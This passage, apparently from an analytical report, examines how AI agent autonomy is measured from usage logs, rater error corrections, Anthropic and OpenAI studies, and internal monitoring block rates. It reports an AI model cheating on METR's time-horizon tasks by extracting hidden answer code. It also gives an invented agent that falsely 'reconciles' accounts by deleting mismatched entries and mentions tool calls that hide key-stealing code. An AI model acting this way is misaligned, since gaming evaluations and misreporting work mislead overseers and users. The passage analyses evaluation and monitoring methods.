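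Both shares measure what the rule would leave to an agent, not what an agent did. Pal and Bhattacharya also tested a simple simulated agent that always chose the most common next step from the older cases. With the 2.0-bit limit, the rule left 42.3% of the recent cases entirely to this agent, but the agent matched every step the company had taken in only 16.1%. The mismatches were not necessarily failures, since a different step may have been just as good. Still, the gap shows that a rule can grant much more autonomy than an agent can use well.

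### Long runs, rare turns and new users

Analysts who cannot process every event take a sample, and how they draw it can change the result. If they pick events at random, each pick is 40 times as likely to come from a run of 200 events as from a run of five. In the invented month, the ten long runs make up 10% of the runs but 82% of the events, so most of the sample would come from them.

Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its usage study, which sampled individual tool calls and therefore overrepresents deployments that make many of them. An analyst who knows how many events each run contains can correct for this bias by weighting each event by one divided by that number. In the example, this lowers the event share from 96% to 82%, the average across runs. Anthropic cannot do this for its customers' own software because it cannot reliably link that software's requests into runs. The corrected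 figure is still not a run share, which requires checking every event in each sampled run.

Figures for how long agents work without a person depend on which part of the distribution a company reports. In Anthropic's data for its coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, was more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile helps show what the most ambitious users do, but it can double without any change in ordinary use. It also depends on few observations, since only about ten turns in a sample of 10,000 lie above it.

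New users can change all of these statistics even if nobody gives the agent more or less freedom. Suppose the company's existing staff do the same work the following month, while new staff add 100 short runs with one approval each. The event share falls from 96% to 93%, and the run share from 5% to 2.5%. The 92nd percentile of run length drops from 200 events to five, because the ten long runs are now the top 5% instead of the top 10%. The user base of Anthropic's coding agent doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which Anthropic suggests as one reason the agent's longest turns became shorter during that time. Following the same group of users from month to month would help separate a change in behaviour from a change in who is using the product.

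### Correcting for a rater's mistakes

The invented log shows whether a person took part. In real logs, a rater often has to infer this from the text of a run, and the rater may be an AI model that makes mistakes. The rater's *sensitivity* is the share of truly autonomous runs that it labels autonomous, and its *specificity* is the share of runs with human involvement that it labels as having it. People estimate both by labeling a sample of runs themselves and comparing their labels with the rater's.

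Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs are autonomous, and the rater has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. It correctly labels 280 of the 400 autonomous runs. It also wrongly labels 12 of the 600 runs with human involvement as autonomous. The company therefore counts 292 runs as autonomous, or 29.2%, when the true share is 40%.

If p is the true share and q the observed share, the general relationship is:

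q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.292 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.272 / 0.68 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI raters.

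Sensitivity is easily confused with the share of a rater's "autonomous" labels that are correct. In the example, 280 of the rater's 292 "autonomous" labels are correct (96%), but it still misses 30% of the autonomous runs. Anthropic found that its own AI rater was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This indicates that the rater underestimates autonomy, but not by how much.

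The direction of the error also depends on the true share. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs are autonomous, the same rater finds seven of them and wrongly adds about 20 others. It reports 2.7% instead of 1%, and most of the runs it counts are not autonomous. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If 0.1% of posts break the rules and a rater wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the posts it flags are acceptable.

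When the true share is neither very low nor very high, a classifier's misses and false alarms can cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for agents, used a classifier that missed 11 of 63 flawed add-ons in a test sample and wrongly flagged eight of 137 sound ones. Correcting for these errors only changed the estimated share of flawed add-ons from 26.1% to 26.5%. The correction could still matter elsewhere, because with the same error rates a true share of 60% would have appeared as about 52%.

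### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the rater separates autonomous runs from non-autonomous ones. A perfect rater has a J of 1. If J is 0, the rater labels runs autonomous equally often whether they are or not, so the observed share contains no information about the true share and the formula divides by zero.

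Problems start well before that point. The table compares the rater above with a much weaker one when the true share is 40%. The last two columns show the corrected share if the company's estimate of specificity is off by two percentage points.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Observed share | Corrected, specificity 2 points too low | Corrected, specificity 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
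| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 29.2% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 49.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

An error of two points is smaller than the typical sampling error, which is about five points when people check 100 runs with human involvement to estimate a specificity of 0.55. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples it.

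The formula can also give a negative share. With a specificity of 0.98, the rater should label at least 2% of runs autonomous even if none are, so an observed share of 1% produces a corrected share of −1.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI model to find similar points in different reviews of scientific papers, set such results to zero. It calculated margins of error by repeating the correction 10,000 times with resampled papers and randomly varied sensitivity and specificity. A company that publishes a corrected autonomy figure should do something similar, because an interval based only on the number of runs ignores the uncertainty about the rater's error rates.

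An observed share of zero is worse, because no correction factor can scale it up. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality check reported no failures in 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Testers also have to measure a rater's accuracy in the same unit as the published figure. Suppose a rater recognises an autonomous event 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it labels a run autonomous only if it labels every event autonomous. It would correctly label 90% of autonomous runs with five events, but only 1.8% of those with 200 events (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). A company that used the 98% in the formula for the share of runs that are autonomous would get a badly wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch in their own estimates, which combine a sensitivity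 for recurring types of defect with a failure rate for individual turns.

Comparing two agents is riskier still, because the rater's error rates can differ between them. Suppose a company measures its rater's sensitivity as 0.70 on an old agent's runs and reuses that number for a new agent, but the new agent's clearer logs raise the sensitivity to 0.80. If the true autonomous share falls from 40% to 36%, the corrected figures show a rise from 40% to 41%. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind when AI models graded other models' answers to test questions. Reusing one set of error rates made the more accurate model look worse, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out chance. Checking a sample of runs from each agent separately fixes this, but it removes much of the saving from using an AI rater.

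### What counts as success

Measures such as TCR@k count only successful tasks, so they also depend on who decides what success is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures capability rather than exercised autonomy, but METR's case shows how far one scoring rule can move a result.

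The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

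| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

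A company faces the same choice about what counts as a success in its own usage log. Suppose only one long run went without human approval or review, and in that run the agent "reconciled" the accounts by deleting the entries that did not match. The share of jobs the agent completed alone is 1% if the company counts this run as a success and zero if it does not.

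## What providers' usage logs show about autonomy

Model providers hold records of far more agents than any one of their customers does. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents from late 2025 and early 2026. It used two datasets, one of whole sessions and one of single actions.

The data on whole sessions come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work. The data on single actions come from Anthropic's public API, through which customers' own software sends requests to the company's models. The API has thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot link their requests into sessions. Anthropic therefore drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had its model, Claude, judge each one from the developer's instructions and the conversation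 up to that point. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and almost every percentile below the 99th also changed little. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

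Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turns get shorter when a model runs faster or an agent splits a job among subagents working in parallel, even though people do no more of the work. Harder tasks make turns longer, and the overall trend is the net result of all these changes. Anthropic suggests that the decline in turn length after mid-January may reflect growth in users and people returning from the holidays, when they moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

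Two other datasets allow a rough comparison. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public repositories whose developers had chosen to publish their agents' logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses the activity data that Claude Code exports, gathered from Jellyfish's customers. Jellyfish sells this kind of analytics, so it benefits if engineering managers believe long agent runs are worth measuring.

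| Source | Claude Code use covered | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive use | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Public sessions from volunteers | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Customers' sessions | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

All three found that most turns are very short and a few are very long. The volunteers' sessions are the better check, because Anthropic did not select them and other researchers can examine the data. They are still an unusual sample. About 16% of the sessions in the whole dataset belong to the company that makes the logging tool, and sessions are missing if the user abandoned everything the agent produced.

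Jellyfish calculates a turn's length in whole minutes by subtracting the first minute from the last and adding one, so its median of one minute is the lowest value the method can produce. That median is compatible with either of the other two medians.

The 94 minutes also include time when the agent was idle. When Jellyfish examined a small sample of the longest runs, it found one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. In another, the agent ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. Nobody had to step in during either run, but the agent did very little work. The length of the longest turns is therefore a better measure of how long an agent went without human input than of how much it accomplished alone.

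### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that some users may have changed the default to match their preferences.

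The rise may also reflect which users reach 750 sessions. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a person had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval requests from the start, so comparing them with newcomers does not show how much any individual changed.

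Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Counting only approvals would suggest that agents become more autonomous as their users gain experience, while counting only interruptions would suggest the opposite.

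Interruptions are a small part of the direction people give agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. An AI rater assigned the pushback labels, so the exact share is uncertain, but the gap is large. An event log records a message such as "no, use the other file" as an ordinary user prompt, so counting only interruptions would misclassify the turn before it as undisturbed work.

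The *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined public records of a different product, GitHub's coding agent, which proposes code changes for people to review. It counts each comment addressed to the agent as an intervention. Several comments therefore count as several interventions even when the agent handles them together in one new round of work. The count leaves out fixes that developers make without addressing the agent.

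Agents can also hand control back by asking a question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Claude also sorted the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

- When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to ask for passwords or access in 12% of cases and for approval or confirmation in 11%.
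- When users interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

Some interruptions therefore resemble closing a frozen program more than supervising an agent's decisions.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. This is the reverse of Anthropic's result, and they describe the difference as surprising. Different definitions of a question may partly explain it. Their example of a clarification is a call to a tool that presents the user with structured options. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions that the agent wrote at the end of an ordinary reply. The two studies also cover different users and periods. Anthropic's claim that the agent stops itself more often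 than people stop it remains in doubt until someone applies one definition to both datasets.

### Who makes the decisions

A person can direct an agent closely by writing detailed instructions, without approving or interrupting anything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure this kind of direction in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI rater read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The paper separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

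On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, though sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These percentages depend on how the rater divides a session into decisions. Choosing a file name can count as much as choosing to delete a database. When the agent proposes three approaches and the user picks one, it is also unclear which of them made the decision. Claude Code stops itself most often in this situation.

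Anthropic compared some of its labels with activity data that Claude Code records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for the type of work, but activity data cannot show who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its raters agreed with a stronger reference model on "the majority" of sessions, which could be anything above half, and the raters and the reference model could make the same mistakes. Anthropic says the sessions can be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Without trustworthy labels, nobody can calculate the error rates needed to correct the result.

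The study also found that people with more expertise in a task got more work out of each prompt. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step on its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the scale's four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), far less than the unadjusted 140%.

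Like the earlier figures on turn length, this study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says that a substantial share of activity is non-interactive use, in which a script can start the agent with nobody at the keyboard. Both studies may well therefore leave out the most independent agents.

### Human involvement in single tool calls

Anthropic reports that 80% of the tool calls in its public API sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

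The word "appeared" is needed because Claude inferred all three from text. Anthropic's manual check showed that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Many conversations contain text written by people who aren't directing the agent, such as the comments that a moderation agent reviews.

The 73% is therefore probably too high. How much too high depends on the error rate, which Anthropic's main text does not give. The prompts, exact definitions and validation details are in an appendix. If Claude never wrongly labelled a call as having no human involvement, but identified only 90% of the calls that truly had none, the corrected figure for human involvement would be 70%. If it identified only half of them, the figure would be 46%.

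Anthropic describes the 80% as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, but it also counts agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions. The 73% is the more relevant limit, and it applies only to human involvement that is visible in the text. The share of calls with a person visibly involved is probably below 73%, but the share of work that a person checks at some point could be above it if customers' staff often review results afterwards.

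Human involvement appeared less common on harder work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Classification errors could also contribute to the gap. If Claude misclassifies other people's text as supervision more often in short, simple conversations, involvement would appear to fall with complexity even if it did not.

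The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not of runs. If an agent makes 124 reversible calls and then sends a customer an email, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible. If every run in the sample had ended this way, the figure would still be 0.8%. That share amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it seemed to operate independently. This differs from human involvement, since an agent can follow exact instructions overnight while nobody is watching. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each point on the scale and says the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one number. It grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

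| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Automated checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys in software | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy, but Anthropic's privacy rules remove groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use by one or two customers would not appear. Some of the remaining groups may involve no real danger. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts are security tests, but it cannot reliably tell tests from real use. Similarly, the autonomy score of 7.7 for trading describes how the request looked, and the trades may not have involved real money.

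*How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than only read or reason, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Use was measured by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. The increase shows that people are equipping agents to do more, but a person may still be approving every change.

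### OpenAI's figures for Codex

In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and four colleagues, all affiliated with OpenAI, analysed the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They measured hours of agent activity per user per day, adding up the durations of turns even when they ran at the same time. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent activity. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running in parallel.

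Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's turn lengths. An employee could reach 2.5 hours with one long turn or with 200 turns of 45 seconds each. Johnston and colleagues also count gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as active time, and exclude longer gaps because the agent is often waiting for the user during them. The three and a half minutes that the bookkeeper took to approve the invoice payment would therefore probably count as work by the agent. Only 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool in the week before 11 June, so many turns were closer to conversation than to independent action.

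Johnston and colleagues also had an AI model estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that users requested. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

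This figure can rise because users make more requests, even if the requests do not become more ambitious. Suppose one request in 100 is for an eight-hour task. A user who makes ten requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one such request, while a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance. The figure also reflects what people asked for, whether or not the agent delivered it. Johnston and colleagues describe intensive use through output volume, task complexity, reusable instructions, running time and the number of parallel agents. None of these measures shows whether a person approved or corrected the work.

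### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, agents could become much more independent without any improvement in the models, because users could decide to supervise them less.

Anthropic bases part of its argument on how steadily the longest turns grew. If better models had caused the increase, it reasons, turn length should have jumped with each release. It takes the smooth growth as a sign that users were building trust or attempting harder tasks with models that could already do the work. But Anthropic plotted a weekly average, which blurs any jump, and a gradual switch by users to a new model would blur it too. Product improvements between releases could also produce smooth growth. In that case, turns would have lengthened because the agent as a whole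 became more capable, not because users started using abilities it already had.

Jellyfish Research separated turns by model and found a less smooth pattern. The 99.9th percentile turn length for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, its successor, that figure started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models are extending long runs, but its figures better support a temporary burst of experimentation, since 90 minutes is within the older model's range.

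OpenAI's data give the overhang argument some indirect support. During one week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI employees who used Codex ran five or more agents at once, while about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. Johnston and colleagues argue that such differences would be unlikely if capability alone determined use. But OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, share techniques and often do work that suits agents. An accounting firm with the same model might have fewer tasks it could safely hand over.

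In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is encouraging that success did not decline as people intervened less. But the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories, while Anthropic reports interventions as an average per session, so the two trends may not describe the same work. Anthropic also did not publish the starting success rate, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

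Claude judged both the difficulty of these tasks and whether they succeeded. Success rates can vary considerably with the standard used. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, the rater judged 91% to 92% of sessions by users rated intermediate or above to be at least partly successful. Only 28% to 33% of these sessions reached "verified success", which requires a judgement of full success and at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request or the user's explicit confirmation.

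Even if the internal figures are accurate, they do not establish an overhang. Employees could have intervened less because the agent improved and needed less help. In that case, capability and exercised autonomy would have risen together, and the gap between them could have stayed the same or shrunk.

Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes at the time of the comparison. The gap between these figures does not by itself show unused capability, because the time horizon measures a person's working time and turn length measures the agent's. An agent that finishes a five-hour human task in 30 minutes produces a 30-minute turn, even if it worked entirely alone.

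Anthropic explains this difference and says in a footnote, "We do not attempt to reason across these metrics". Yet its main text concludes that the two kinds of evidence together suggest that models receive less latitude than they can handle. Jellyfish Research explicitly confuses the two metrics when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

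The conditions also differ. METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences, while a Claude Code turn ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for deciding when to leave an agent alone. If an agent fails half of its five-hour tasks and a failure could damage a company's accounts, frequent checks are sensible and don't mean that the company is underusing the agent. Many users may also have only small jobs for the agent, which would keep turns short however much they trusted it.

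Some users could plausibly supervise their agents less without getting worse results, but none of these figures shows how many users or how much less. A direct test would require fewer approvals from a randomly chosen group of users, keep the model the same for everyone and compare the quality of the finished work. *Wink* (2026) shows that companies can run controlled comparisons on live coding agents, although it tested a different change, a system for recovering from the agent's own misbehaviour. Engineers whose agent had the system averaged 4.2% fewer interventions per session than a control group without it. That is much smaller than the 39% fall inside Anthropic, but the control group makes it possible to attribute the difference to the system.

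## How laboratories rate the automation of their own research

Usage data describe sessions and tool calls, but Anthropic has published a figure for all of its own AI research and development (R&D). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work. It also covers how the company monitors its agents and divides its computing power. Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to follow how far AI is building the next version of itself.

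### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic calls the measure the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. An article on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), sets out the method:

1. Anthropic sampled work records, messages on Slack (a workplace chat service) and other internal documents from July 2026, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
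2. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude rater assigned automation levels on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was rated AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 (collaboration) or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was rated AL5 (full autonomy).

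Some news coverage blurred these levels. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of staff's work, as if this came on top of the 26%, but the 90% includes the 26%.

Messages and documents can contain information that an event log lacks, such as a researcher's reasons for choosing one experiment over another. But employees wrote them for colleagues, not for measurement. A decision two people made at a whiteboard may not be recorded anywhere, while software usually records an agent's actions automatically.

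### What "26% of the work" could mean

Turning ratings into a percentage requires deciding how much each task counts. IT之家 doesn't give these weights, which can affect the percentage as much as the ratings do. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of work | Level | Tasks | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed software tests | AL4 | 60 | 60 |
| Running standard evaluations | AL3 | 25 | 100 |
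| Designing training methods | AL3 | 10 | 200 |
| Choosing research priorities | AL2 | 5 | 140 |
| All | | 100 | 500 |

AI leads one of the four types of work, or 25%. It also leads 60% of the tasks and 12% of the staff hours.

Weighting tasks by staff hours can understate automation, because those hours shrink when automation succeeds. If Claude takes over more of the test fixing and staff spend 30 hours on it instead of 60, the AL4 share falls from 12% to about 6%. Counting tasks instead can raise the share even if people do the difficult work exactly as before, because agents make small jobs quicker and staff may ask for many more of them.

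A count of tasks also depends on how people document their work. A small software fix often has its own entry in a tracking system, while a month of thinking about what to train next might produce one message. Weighting each task by its contribution to the finished model would be the best way to assess whether AI is building its successor, but someone would have to estimate those contributions.

### The rise since February

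Anthropic drew the tasks for its index from July 2026 but reports a value for February. Its chart goes back to August 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A company could calculate earlier values by looking up July's tasks in older records or by drawing a new list of tasks for each month.

A fixed list keeps the mix of work the same, like the basket of goods in a price index, so a change in the result reflects a change in how people and agents do that work. But July's list omits tasks that staff had dropped by then, and it may include tasks that hardly existed in February, such as checking the output of a dozen agents. A new list each month avoids this problem, but the index could then rise because the company took on more work that agents do well.

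The levels can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose each of the 378 finest categories counts equally and the rater assigns AL4 once AI does 60% of the work in a category. In February, AI does 55% of the work in 98 categories and less than 50% in the others, so the index is zero. If AI's share then grows by ten percentage points in every category, those 98 categories reach AL4 and the index rises to 26%. The real change could have been much larger than ten points, but the index alone doesn't show how large.

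For the same reason, the index is hard to extrapolate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was, but the tasks still at AL3 may be there because they are harder to hand over.

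The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in passages quoted by thezvi, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was told that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and less from fully autonomous contributions. This is consistent with the index having nothing at AL5, but it doesn't show how much the work at AL4 contributed.

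### Claude as the rater of Claude's work

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. One Claude investigates and another assigns the level, so the investigator does not grade its own findings. However, two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If the investigator overlooks a conversation in which a researcher rejected the agent's plan, the rater may never see it.

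Under 1% of the work in February was labelled AL4, so at most about 1% of lower-level work can have been wrongly labelled as AL4 that month. If Anthropic rated August's work in the same way and the error rate stayed the same, these mistakes account for less than one percentage point of August's 26%. Missed AL4 work could be the larger error. If only 70% of AL4 work was labelled correctly, the reported share would be 26% when the true share was about 37%.

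But the error rate may well have risen. In February, little of the work may have been close to the line between AL3 and AL4, so the rater had few difficult cases. By August it probably had many. Suppose it correctly recognised 90% of AL4 work that month but wrongly promoted 15% of everything else. Rogan and Gladen's correction would then put the true share at about 15%:

(0.26 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) ≈ 0.15

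It is also unclear whether Claude's ratings make the index too high or too low. If Claude overestimates human involvement here, as it did when it labelled single tool calls, the index is too low. Missing records of meetings and conversations would make it too high, because Claude would not see the people who directed the work.

A high figure benefits Anthropic in two ways. It helps advertise Claude, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November that the company was about to sell shares to the public. It also supports the chief executive's argument that the industry should slow down. These interests don't show that the ratings are wrong, but they are reasons to want ratings from outside the company.

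Claude can apply the same interpretation of the scale to thousands of tasks every month, which would be expensive with human raters. This makes the ratings consistent, but they can still be wrong. A better test would have the people who did the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's labels. Staff judgements also have problems, as METR (2026) argued about an earlier Anthropic survey, but their mistakes would differ from Claude's. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor metrics like this one.

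### What a block rate leaves out

Anthropic published its monitoring figures alongside the index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 (0.002%), or at least 21,000 in total.

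The monitor can block a harmless action or allow a harmful one, and the block rate does not distinguish these errors from correct decisions. A rate of one block in 47,000 decisions therefore does not show how often the agents went wrong. The invented cases below all have this block rate across a billion decisions.

| Case | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
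|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor makes no mistakes | 21,300 | 21,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor catches one harmful action in ten | 213,000 | 21,300 | 0 | 191,700 |
| Monitor blocks only harmless actions | 0 | 0 | 21,300 | 0 |

Changes in the rate are equally ambiguous. A fall could mean that agents behave better, that the monitor misses more, or that agents make more trivial calls, which add to the total without adding blocks. If an agent retries a blocked action five times, the log may show six blocks for one problem.

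The company could tell these cases apart by having people review the blocked actions and a random sample of the allowed ones. If reviewers find nothing harmful in n randomly chosen actions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one in 47,000 allowed actions is harmful, they would have to check about 141,000 and find none harmful. Testers could instead plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops. This takes less work, but it only measures how well the monitor catches the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

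A second system examines transcripts after the agents have acted. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. These figures imply that it examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that about one in every one to two million reaches a person this way. Because the system selects the cases that look most serious, the 50 are useful for finding incidents but can't show how common problems are.

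The two systems probably don't count the same activity. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, August would have produced roughly 220 to 440 million. A billion decisions would then average only two to five per transcript, which is very few for an agent doing engineering work. Dividing the number of blocks by the number of transcripts would therefore give an unreliable rate.

Employees also supervise their own agents, so the 50 cases are only part of all human review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have built tools to monitor the agents' work. The person supervising a task at AL4 may therefore see only a summary of what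 the agent did.

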